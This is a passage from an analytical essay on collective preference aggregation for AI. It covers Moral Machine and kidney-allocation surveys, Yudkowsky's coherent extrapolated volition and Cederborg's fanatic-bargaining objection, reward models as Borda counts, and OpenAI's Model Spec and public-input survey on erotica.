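W(x) = (1/N) Σ βᵢ·x

The algorithm computes his sum with equal weights, except that it adds up people's moral judgements rather than how much they want things. It counts the judgements of the people in the road only if they visited the website.

Averaging also fails to distinguish voters who think a car must never consider social status from voters who have no opinion, since both would give the executive and the homeless person equal weights. If 999 voters out of 1,000 give them equal weights and the last slightly favours executives, the average slightly favours executives. In a choice between one executive and one homeless person, the car then spares the executive every time, although the 999 may have thought they were voting for a random choice.

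Minorities who disagree with the majority don't get their share of influence either. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a population of two groups, each with uniform views. Treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the arrows is φ, the groups disagree in a fraction φ/180° of cases. The average arrow makes an angle γ with the majority's, and the minority wins γ/φ of the disputes. For a minority with a share α of the population,

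tan γ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

A minority of 30% that disagrees with the majority in half of all cases (φ = 90°) wins about 26% of the disputes. If it disagrees in five cases out of six (φ = 150°), it wins about one dispute in eight. These figures assume that both groups answer honestly. If they answer strategically, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome where neither group randomises its answers, because the majority can exaggerate its views enough to cancel the minority's.

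Picking one voter at random to decide each case would let the minority decide 30% of the disputes and remove voters' reason to exaggerate. It would also sometimes let somebody with appalling views make a life-and-death decision. Feffer and colleagues would rather have the groups talk to each other than rely on a voting formula alone.

### Do people stand by their answers?

All these systems rely on the assumption that people would give the same answers if asked again a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeating some kidney comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, and shuffled the order of the patients and their traits to make repeats harder to recognise.

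People hardly ever changed their minds about a pair of patients when nearly everyone agreed, but when opinion was divided, they departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on average. In one such pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, while the second would gain 20 but had waited longer and could work more hours afterwards. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient, and individuals departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time. Careless clicking probably isn't the main reason, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in under 2% of cases.

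A larger follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to repeated questions varied 6–20% of the time. Models' error rates were 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Some people seemed to answer partly at random, while others moved towards simpler rules that used fewer of the patients' traits.

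Random changes should mostly cancel out when responses are averaged, but if many people stop considering the same trait, its weight will shift. They might have changed their minds after thinking about it, or they might just be tired of the survey. Keswani and colleagues ask which version of a person an AI system should follow when the two differ, and conclude that it depends on why she changed, which can't be inferred from her choices alone.

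Having to explain an answer might also change it. Keswani and colleagues asked people to describe their reasoning only after the final session, so their study couldn't test this. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research by Chan and colleagues in which people's judgements about kidney allocation varied with the kind and source of feedback they received. That suggests people hadn't fully settled their views before the survey began.

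Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave several language models kidney dilemmas and found that they ranked patients' traits very differently from people. The models also rarely expressed indecision, even when offered a coin toss, while people did so more readily. Further training on a small number of human answers often brought the models closer to people in both respects, though it would presumably also teach them to count drinking against patients as people do.

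### What people hold against the drinker

A preference for the light drinker could reflect disapproval of heavier drinking, or a view about need, prognosis or fairness. The same is true of most of the traits in these studies.

| The person who loses out | Need, prognosis or fairness | Disapproval or prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Is 70 | Has fewer years to gain and has already had a long life | Old people are a burden |
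| Has had skin cancer | May not live long enough to benefit | None that is obvious |
| Drank heavily | May damage the new kidney, or helped to cause the illness | Heavy drinking is wrong |
| Crossed illegally | Took the risk knowingly | Lawbreakers deserve what they get |
| Is homeless | None that is obvious | Poor people matter less |

Any allocation rule needs some view about prognosis and fairness, so we can't object to the middle column just because it concerns other people. But the choice, like Owen's request, looks the same whichever column it came from. Freedman and colleagues told participants how much a patient used to drink, but not whether drinking had caused the kidney failure or would shorten the life of the transplant.

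A better survey could separate people's motives by adding facts. If people are told that doctors expect both patients' transplants to last equally long and they still prefer the light drinker, prognosis isn't their whole reason. If they still prefer the light drinker after also being told that the heavy drinker's kidneys failed because of an inherited disease, their preference probably comes from disapproval.

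Keswani and colleagues' scenarios partly reveal why a participant penalises past drinking, because they list the years of life to be gained and the risk of rejection separately from it. A participant who penalises drinking when those two factors are equal is less likely to be thinking about prognosis. She may still believe that people who damage their own health should wait longer, which is a view about fairness. We could check whether she applies that view to everyone by asking about a patient who ignored his doctor's advice about blood pressure. If she excuses him and not the drinker, responsibility is probably not her real reason.

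### What official bodies ask about drinking

Official rules mostly avoid judging a patient's past. Freedman and colleagues specified drinking "prior to diagnosis" because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the kidney waiting list. The priorities in the American national kidney exchange include whether the patient has previously donated an organ and which hospital registered the pair. A 2015 proposal would have added how hard the patient is to match and whether an earlier exchange had failed. None of these criteria involves judging how the patient has lived, though somebody had to decide that each was fair.

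Liver programmes face the issue more often, since drinking is a common cause of liver failure. Many have required patients with alcohol-related disease to go six months without a drink before joining the list. The usual reasons are that some livers recover in that time and that a patient who relapses may damage the new one. Unlike a score based on past drinking, this requirement depends on behaviour the patient can still change. But a patient who will die within six months can't meet it, however well she would have done after a transplant, so a rule that officials defend on medical grounds has the same effect on her as a punishment.

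In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued rules that put human life ahead of animal life, as most Moral Machine participants did, but prohibit distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that follows this rule will have to explain it to a public that strongly prefers to spare children. A carmaker that followed the rule would have to discard much of what the voting system learned, including the weights that distinguish executives from homeless people.

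### If the filter removes everything

Dworkin's filter, applied strictly, would exclude far more than the German rule. It would remove nearly all of the 8,092 kidney comparisons and 40 million crash decisions, because hardly any respondents were asking for something for themselves, which makes their preferences external. There are some exceptions, though, since someone who expects to ride in driverless cars has a personal stake in whether they protect passengers or pedestrians, and a participant might picture herself on the kidney waiting list.

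A hospital that applies the filter still has guidance on allocating kidneys. Each patient wants a kidney, which is a personal preference. Counting those preferences equally gives the first stage of Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, which arranges as many transplants as possible. The filter removes only the second stage, which breaks ties. The hospital still has to break them somehow, but it could use a lottery, time spent waiting or expected years of benefit.

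Somebody has to choose among those rules, and if a committee does, its opinions are external preferences too. But the committee can at least publish its reasons so that patients can challenge them, whereas a heavy drinker who learns that her score is 0.103 has no reasons to challenge.

So I think the result counts mainly against the method, which collects verdicts without reasons and then treats their popularity as a measure of what a patient is owed. The strict filter still seems to exclude too much in one respect. If allocating kidneys by lottery and by expected years of benefit are both defensible, asking the public to choose between them is a decent way to decide, for the same reason that it seemed acceptable to count opinions about a fair tax. People would be voting on a rule for everyone, including themselves, rather than on whether a particular kind of person deserves a kidney.

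Freedman and colleagues' first survey was close to this, since it asked which traits a policy ought to consider. They report that most participants did not find race acceptable, so it was left out of the comparisons. Participants readily accepted health behaviour. A step like this removes a prejudice only if most people reject it.

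## Carrying out humanity's wishes when some want others harmed

The kidney survey could screen out a prejudice only if most people already rejected it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to consult the better judges we would be if we knew more and had thought for longer. He proposed that an AI system powerful enough to determine the future should act on what humanity would then want, which he called its coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

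The proposal extends Harsanyi's informed preferences from one person to everybody, and the doubts about whether a fully informed self makes sense also apply to it. Harsanyi used a separate rule to remove malicious preferences, but Yudkowsky refused to add one, which creates a further problem for the proposal.

### What the system would extrapolate

Yudkowsky's simplest example resembles Ron's choice of medicine. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, which is actually in box B. His decision is for A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B. For harder questions, the system would predict what Fred would want if:

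- he knew more;
- he thought faster, which includes thinking better;
- he were more the person he wishes he were;
- he had grown up further together with other people, so that the prediction includes how they would influence each other.

A prediction of Fred's future wishes deserves less trust when those wishes are hard to predict (Yudkowsky calls this spread), when they contradict each other (muddle), or when they are hard to explain to the present Fred (distance). Fred's wishes are muddled, for example, if he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.

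Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%, so this isn't majority voting. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to stop the system from doing something than to make it do something. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone would agree on not being turned into paperclips, but not on pizza toppings. The system should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If it found no coherent wishes, it should shut down safely.

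The easy veto would protect people from most fanatics, but Yudkowsky wasn't sure CEV should include it from the start. He meant CEV as a first step that could replace itself with whatever humanity turned out to want. Two days after writing the rules about coherence, he decided that requiring compromise might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct, so he moved the rules to a list of features that people might choose later.

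### Why not write down a moral code?

One of his reasons is that any list of principles leaves things out. He imagines human values as a sum with 245 terms. A programmer who wrote down ten principles would capture about ten of those terms, imperfectly, and the system would sacrifice the other 235 whenever they conflicted with those ten. For example, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom.

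Another reason is that the programmers' morals may be wrong. According to Arbital, if the ancient Greeks had built such a system, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky asks what advice we would give al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He says we would tell them to work out what they and everybody else would want if they knew more, instead of writing in their own morality. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he follows it. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) presents this as a general approach to machine ethics, in which a system discovers what goals we would want on reflection.

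This is a strong argument against a fixed code, but programmers who avoid one still make moral choices. They decide what counts as being better informed, how to combine people's wishes, and whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

The Arbital proposal includes every living human, including young children and people in tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead, partly because "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people might accept without conflict. A commenter on the page doubts that people would agree so easily, since the rich could propose weighting people by their present influence and parents of large families could propose counting future generations.

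In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the option of starting with living adults and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether anyone else's wishes should count. Those left out would depend entirely on other people's external preferences. They could still do well if the people included cared about them, but Bostrom warns that if the system acts only on broad agreement, ungenerous people could block protection for animals or digital minds.

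### Would hatred survive reflection?

Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

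This works because Fred already disapproves of hatred. A man who is proud of his hatred and wants more of it would presumably become more hateful if he were more like the person he wishes he were. Yudkowsky thinks most people do want to be kinder, but he calls his own evidence for this worthless.

His other answer is that hatred tends to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted good things for everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. But hatred cancels only when the two sides are evenly matched, and the residents and the applicant in the law school calculation were not.

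Yudkowsky concedes that the result could be bad. If only 20% of people would become kind on reflection, the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. Among the voters, this would hurt only the 20% who cared.

One of Yudkowsky's readers wanted certain rights to hold whatever the majority said. Yudkowsky replied that a system could learn of such rights only from people, and that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, "I would get at least three Wrong." However, he guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would add its own bill of rights.

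Yudkowsky would allow an off switch, though. A "Last Judge" could look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the judge might reject a good change because it looks horrifying. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. If one of them had been the judge, his disapproval would have overridden everyone else's wishes.

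Arbital describes a more elaborate check in which the people who contributed to the project get a limited say, also through their extrapolated volitions:

1. The system works out everyone's CEV, and the contributors' CEV accepts or rejects it.
2. If they reject it, the system tries again without the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would neither ask what others want nor care about their welfare. The contributors' CEV votes again.
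3. If they reject that too, the system shuts down.

The second step is a filter like Harsanyi's, but it tests what people would do with power rather than whether a particular wish is malicious. Arbital defends it as poetic justice, since someone who thinks it fine to act without regard for others can't fairly complain when others leave him out. The filter would exclude a sadist, but it might not exclude an inquisitor who listens to heretics, cares about their souls, and concludes that they need to suffer.

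### One fanatic and ninety-nine others

Arbital mentions a parliament as a way to combine conflicting wishes, which Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people unsure which moral theory is right. In the version for CEV, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain and then vote on what the system should do. They must act as though each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This pretence gives minorities some bargaining power, since otherwise any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

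Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that this gives a few fanatics far too much power. He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from mispredicting what people want.

The following numbers are an illustration, not his. Of 100 people, 99 want the same good future, which is worth 1 to each of them. Leaving the world as it is would be worth 0. The last person is a fanatic who wants the others to suffer as much as possible, which would be worth −1,000 to each of them. If the delegates can't agree, they expect a lottery over everyone's favourite outcome. For each of the 99, that is worth

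0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

The fanatic's delegate now offers to vote for a lesser punishment, worth −5 to each of the others, if they all do the same. Since −5 is better than −9.01, they accept, and all 100 delegates vote to punish 99 of the people they represent. The fanatic gains too. Suppose he values the good future at 0, the lesser punishment at 50 and the maximum punishment at 100. The lottery is then worth only 1 to him, while the deal is worth 50.

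The lottery was never going to take place, so the 99 agreed to be punished to avoid a risk that existed only in the rules of the debate. If they had voted for the good future, it would have won by 99 votes to 1.

The example has the same structure as Cederborg's. His fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer and aren't bluffing. The numbers were chosen to meet two conditions he states: the fanatics prefer a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one, and so do the heretics. Without the first condition, the fanatic may be unwilling to compromise and so win no concessions. If his values were the exact reverse of everyone else's, the lottery would be worth 9.01 to him, and he would turn down a punishment worth only 5. He would then vote for the maximum and lose by 99 to 1.

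Cederborg says the lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, provided the AI can think of something far worse to threaten. In his example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures them for 10¹⁵ years. A reader suggested that an example with five people, some cake and a spanking would have made the same point. The arithmetic supports this, because if a share p of the people are fanatics, the others will give up their good future entirely when the threat is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as that future is good.

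| Fanatics | How many times worse the threat must be |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 |
| 1 in 8 billion | About 8 billion |

In the argument about sadism, a large crowd with mild ill will could outweigh one victim, but here a tiny minority can defeat a large crowd if it wants something terrible enough. The last rows depend on whether anything can be that bad. If no fate is more than a million times as bad as a good life is good, a single fanatic among eight billion people could extract only about one eight-thousandth of everyone's good future. Even then, fanatics who made up 1% of humanity could extract almost anything.

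Yudkowsky accepted the objection. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, he says that if 1% of people want hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, that 1% could "steal the entire future". He agrees that bargaining shouldn't start from a lottery, but he proposes no alternative there.

### What if nothing happens when talks fail?

The obvious alternative is to leave the world as it is if the delegates can't agree. The 99 would then refuse any deal worth less than 0 to them, and the threat of torture would disappear.

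The fanatic could still demand a large bribe. Suppose an AI can make 200 cakes, and the fanatic dislikes each cake that somebody else gets as much as he likes a cake of his own. He will agree to let each of the 99 other people have one only if he gets at least 99 himself. He might end up with 101 cakes, though nobody suffers.

Some people may not accept any bribe. A man might think that any AI with the power to punish heretics is obliged to do so, and prefer no AI to one that doesn't. If a single heretic objects to being punished, no plan is acceptable to both of them, and the system does nothing for anyone. Such people may be rare, since fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, but when eight billion people each have a veto, one such person is enough to prevent agreement.

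Doing nothing also favours whoever is already doing well. The commenter on Arbital makes this point by asking what a decent person should do if he became dictator of the world tomorrow. He could divide all resources equally or leave everything alone, and people would have reasonable objections to both.

### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg argues that the problem arises because the system adopts wishes about Steve without giving Steve any real influence over which ones. He proposes counting a wish about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approves of counting it. The same rule protects everyone whose wishes the system consults. In the illustration, the fanatic's wish to punish the others no longer counts, so his delegate has nothing to threaten them with.

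Unlike Dworkin's filter, this rule keeps most kind external preferences, such as a mother's hope that her daughter gets into university. It also helps with one of Yudkowsky's objections to starting from each person's separate wishes. He worried that a baby's extrapolated wishes might not include growing into a human adult. Under Cederborg's rule, the parents' concern for their baby would count.

A lot depends on what makes a wish "about Steve". If only wishes that mention him qualify, a fanatic could still ask for all heretics to suffer. But Steve could veto almost everything, including a new road past his house, if every wish that affects him qualifies. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading would stop the torture, which seems right. The bar next door would be a harder case, because a neighbour who wants it closed on the grounds that drinking is bad for Steve is concerned about his well-being,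 whether or not Steve agrees.

The rule also doesn't protect beings whose wishes the system never consulted. For example, it doesn't protect new minds that someone wants to create and torture, because that wish isn't about any existing person. Cederborg presents the rule as a sign that better designs exist, and calls the requirement behind it necessary but not sufficient.

Yudkowsky would object that any such protection is a right that programmers wrote in. He preferred a collective starting point because humanity could move from there to individual rights, whereas a system that began with fixed individual rights could never move back. That is a good reason to be wary of detailed rights, but a weaker one against a ban on torturing people who don't consent, because wrongly including that ban would do far less harm than wrongly leaving it out. His own view that a "no" should be easier to establish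 than a "yes" also supports the ban. Even a modest protected sphere can conflict with a unanimous wish, as with Sen's two readers, but that drawback seems small here.

### Counting only wishes about one's own life

A stricter fix would apply Dworkin's filter and count only what people want for themselves. This would exclude the fanatic's wish to harm others without anyone having to decide which wishes are kind.

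Filtering out external preferences also excludes the concern some people have for those outside the boundary. According to Arbital, animals would probably be safe under CEV because most people would gain little from hurting them, while a minority would care strongly about protecting them. The filter would remove that minority's concern. The same problem arises with Yudkowsky's worry about tortured minds. Suppose the victims themselves aren't counted, 80 people in 100 each gain 1 from being allowed to create such minds, and the other 20 each object with a strength of 10. Adding up all 100 people's preferences gives 80 − 200 = −120, so the system forbids it. Counting only what they want for themselves gives +80, so the system allows it.

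The Arbital commenter adds that many people have preferences about the world beyond their own lives, and considers these the most important preferences from an altruistic point of view. Russell's filter would keep the benevolent ones and remove only ill will, but the system would then have to distinguish a cruel wish from a sincere belief about what people deserve.

### Relying on reflection alone

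In a comment on the LessWrong post *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg argues that sincere morality can be as dangerous as malice. The belief that heretics deserve eternal torture keeps reappearing in history among people who are trying to be good. More facts might correct a believer's mistake about God, but not a conviction that certain people deserve to suffer if it doesn't rest on any factual belief.

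How many people reflection has to reform depends on how the system combines wishes. If strong opposition can block a harmful plan, reflection has to reform only enough people to keep the fanatics from winning. If the delegates bargain knowing that a lottery will decide the outcome should they fail to agree, it has to reform nearly all the fanatics. Suppose ten million people want others tortured, and reflection reforms 99.9% of them. The remaining 10,000 are one in 800,000 of the world's population, and by the formula above they could still take everyone's good future by threatening something about 800,000 times as bad as that future is good. It is therefore reasonable to hope that reflection will reform people, but unwise to rely on it alone.

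### Replies from 2025

Cederborg extended his argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) to every AI designed to do what a group wants. He compares the group to a man called Gregg and its members to Gregg's cells. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living body behind, an AI that serves him well will destroy all his cells. Cederborg argues that nobody should be surprised if an AI that serves humanity well is similarly bad for individual humans.

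The comparison goes too far, because people's wishes help to determine what the group wants, whereas Gregg doesn't consult his cells. But one person's influence among billions is tiny, and Cederborg is right that a group has no single will until somebody chooses a rule for settling its disagreements. One commenter, Noosphere89, argued that any such rule involves value judgements, so designers who claim to follow society end up following their own idea of what is good. His argument applies equally to Cederborg's repair and to the parliament.

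Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought developers were very unlikely to build anything like CEV. He expected them to build AI that follows instructions, both because it is easier and because they would rather it served their own goals than everyone's. He wanted researchers to look for flaws in that plan first. Cederborg answered that the two plans are compatible, since Arbital recommends starting with a limited AI that carries out tasks and attempting CEV only later. Whoever controlled the limited AI might then have to choose its successor in a hurry, for fear of losing power to people with different values. They couldn't simply ask the AI which rule to use, because any answer would already depend on some way of settling people's disagreements.

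## Chatbots and requests that other people disapprove of

Companies that sell AI that follows instructions have to decide which lawful instructions it should refuse. OpenAI consulted the public about this in 2025. One of its sample requests, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was for "a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini", with explicit language allowed. Suppose the request comes from an adult called Elena, who will read the story alone. Many people would rather no chatbot wrote it for her. Some worry that users will become dependent on such stories or that children will get hold of them, and others simply think erotic fiction is wrong.

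Their disapproval can affect what Elena gets in two ways. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training may mark the story down, and the company may write a rule against it.

### What a rating is a preference about

Raters often judge answers to requests that somebody else wrote. A rater who sees Elena's request and two possible replies might pick one of them because:

- he thinks she would like it better;
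- he would like it better if he had made the request himself;
- he thinks it is what a chatbot ought to give people.

Views about what chatbots ought to give people, including disapproval and worries about harm and fairness, are external preferences. A guess about what Elena would like also concerns somebody else, but the company can treat it as evidence of her personal preference, much as a doctor might treat parents' wishes as evidence of what is good for a baby. Dworkin's filter would therefore let a company use ratings to find out what users want, but not count them as votes on what users may have. A rater who dislikes all erotic fiction provides poor evidence about which novella Elena would enjoy.

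The company could ask Elena instead, but even people's ratings of the answers they receive themselves cause problems when a company combines them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with an invented college-admissions chatbot. Its developers ask customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

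Suppose 80% of customers each lose 1 unit by having to read about the grant, and 20% each gain 50. Mentioning it is worth an average of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units per customer, but 80% of the ratings are against it. These ratings are all personal preferences, but they work like external ones because the company uses rich customers' tastes to decide what poor customers see.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that influences a rating but never reaches the reward model "hidden context". In the example it is the customer's income. In Elena's case it would include the rater's religion, his views about sex and which of the three reasons he had in mind.

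### How much raters disagree

Raters' moral views affect their ratings. In a 2022 study of toxic language, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on these raters' answers would reproduce their prejudices.

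In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to record people's reasons along with their choices. They asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of several contested requests. Participants then rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After cleaning the data, the team had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

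The criteria often conflicted. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, others wanted the Islamic context, and others wanted the answer to point out the drawbacks for women. For each request the team also made a list of at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that these lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

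Another request came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". According to the short list for this request, the answer should affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones. If the parent's beliefs are conservative, the raters have put their disapproval of those beliefs into the standard for a good answer. Religious traditionalists can face disapproval just as Elena can. The parent's case is harder, though, because the conversation will affect a child, and a rater may be thinking of the child's welfare.

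Hitzig and colleagues then tested how well the criteria predicted people's choices between new answers. People chose the answer that met the criteria better in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The criteria were more accurate for the group as a whole, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order as the average of everyone's rankings.

### How a reward model merges them

A reward model has to give each answer one score, whatever the raters disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual way of fitting these scores ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

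Suppose 100 raters rank three replies to Elena: the explicit novella she asked for, a tame version that leaves out the sex scenes, and a refusal. Sixty raters rank them in that order. The other 40 disapprove of erotica and rank the tame version first, the refusal second and the explicit novella last.

| Reply | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
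| Explicit novella | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60% |
| Tame version | 60 | 80 | 140 | 70% |
| Refusal | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20% |

The tame version wins, although 60 of the 100 raters would give Elena what she asked for. Those 60 rank the tame version second and the other 40 rank it first, so it rarely ranks far below another version.

The proof is short. The reward model gives reply y a score r(y), and predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is the choice model from the discussion of clicks. If y wins more comparisons in the data than the model predicts, raising r(y) improves the fit, and if y wins fewer, lowering it does. At the best fit, then, each reply's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

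Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the reply with the larger share of wins must have the higher score.

The best-fitting scores for Elena's three replies are about 1.55 for the tame version, 1.24 for the explicit one and 0 for the refusal. With these scores, the model predicts that 42% of raters would choose the explicit novella over the tame one, but 60% do. It can't do better because no three scores fit all the comparisons at once.

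A small gap in scores can make a large difference to what the chatbot writes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, gives the formula. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β·r), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the company pushes the chatbot towards high scores. If the untrained chatbot was equally likely to write either version and β is 10, the trained one writes the tame version about 21 times as often as the explicit one, even though the raters were split 60 to 40 in favour of the explicit one.

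The result also depends on choices that look like technical details.

| What changes | Which reply wins |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Tame version |
| The company never shows raters a refusal | Explicit novella |
| The company shows raters four near-identical explicit versions | Explicit novella |
| The company keeps only the majority's choice for each pair | Explicit novella |
| Both groups misreport their preferences | Refusal |

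Near-identical versions matter because a reply's score depends on which other replies it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues note that chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of copies raters see may have little to do with what anyone prefers. They also report that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. Recording results this way produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. Under this rule, the 40 disapproving raters have no effect on Elena's answer.

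The last row shows why raters might lie. The 60 can get the explicit novella by pretending to like a refusal better than the tame version. The 40 can respond by pretending to like a refusal best. The refusal then wins, though it was nobody's real first choice. A single rater among thousands has little to gain from lying, but an organised campaign might try it.

All these results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models have to estimate scores for replies nobody has rated, so they match the Borda count only roughly.

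### Mild distaste and strong hatred count alike

Comparisons don't record how strongly raters feel. A rater who finds the novella slightly embarrassing and one who is appalled by it each cast one vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover people's average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. The Borda ranking matches average utility if people differ from the average in the same random way for every answer. But disapproval is concentrated on particular answers, so that condition fails for the requests that other people disapprove of.

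A reward model gives each person the same influence per comparison, however strong their preferences are. This could hurt Elena, because the story may matter much more to her than to most of the people who dislike it. The low-income students lose out for the same reason. Equal influence also gives some protection against fanatics, whereas in the parliament of delegates one person could extract concessions by wanting something terrible enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

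They propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer, to show how much raters would disagree about it. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of requests designed to trick a chatbot. When they ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each predicted range, the best version of their model reduced this to 13%, and it judged the helpfulness of ordinary answers almost as well as the ordinary model.

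When someone asks for instructions on building a weapon, it makes sense to listen to the most worried raters. But the same method would treat Elena's novella as risky because some raters hate it, and would come close to giving the most disapproving 1% a veto. It would be better to use the predicted range to find the requests that divide people, so that somebody can decide about them openly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend examining such cases by hand.

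### OpenAI's rules and its survey

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its announcement of a major update, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), promises users the freedom to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, with guardrails against real harm. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions take priority over users'. The only content the Spec prohibits in every context is sexual content involving minors. It classes erotica and gore as "sensitive" content, which the models may produce in some circumstances.

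Six months later, OpenAI compared these rules with public opinion. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the survey of about 1,000 people from which Hitzig and colleagues later took their criteria. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranked the answers and explained their rankings. For each request, the researchers generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about the best reply, and one with an existing model, GPT-4o.

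The researchers had an AI model rank the same answers according to its interpretation of the Model Spec, which the participants hadn't read, and compared its rankings with theirs. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The figure is also an average across many topics, so the result for contested topics could be quite different.

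To turn disagreements into proposals, a researcher read people's explanations and drafted changes. Separately, an AI model looked for patterns and tested how much possible changes improved agreement. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Proposals then went to an internal review, and the team didn't show participants the final versions.

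OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults among the changes the company held back.

So OpenAI was stricter on erotica than the people it had consulted, but it had reasons for caution. Participants judged each answer by itself, and OpenAI uses erotica to illustrate a limitation of this method, because nobody had to weigh it against children's safety or users' emotional dependence. Someone who approves of Elena's novella may not have thought about how a chatbot would know that she is an adult.

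### The adult mode that never arrived

In October 2025, two months after the survey came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. He said the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits for films, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora*. Futurism reported that, after a public argument about the announcement, he called erotica just one example of giving adults more freedom.

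The change was due in December 2025, alongside systems for checking and predicting users' ages. Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT's 'Erotic Mode'* says executives later promised a dedicated adult mode for the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 the company delayed the mode, then put it on hold indefinitely.

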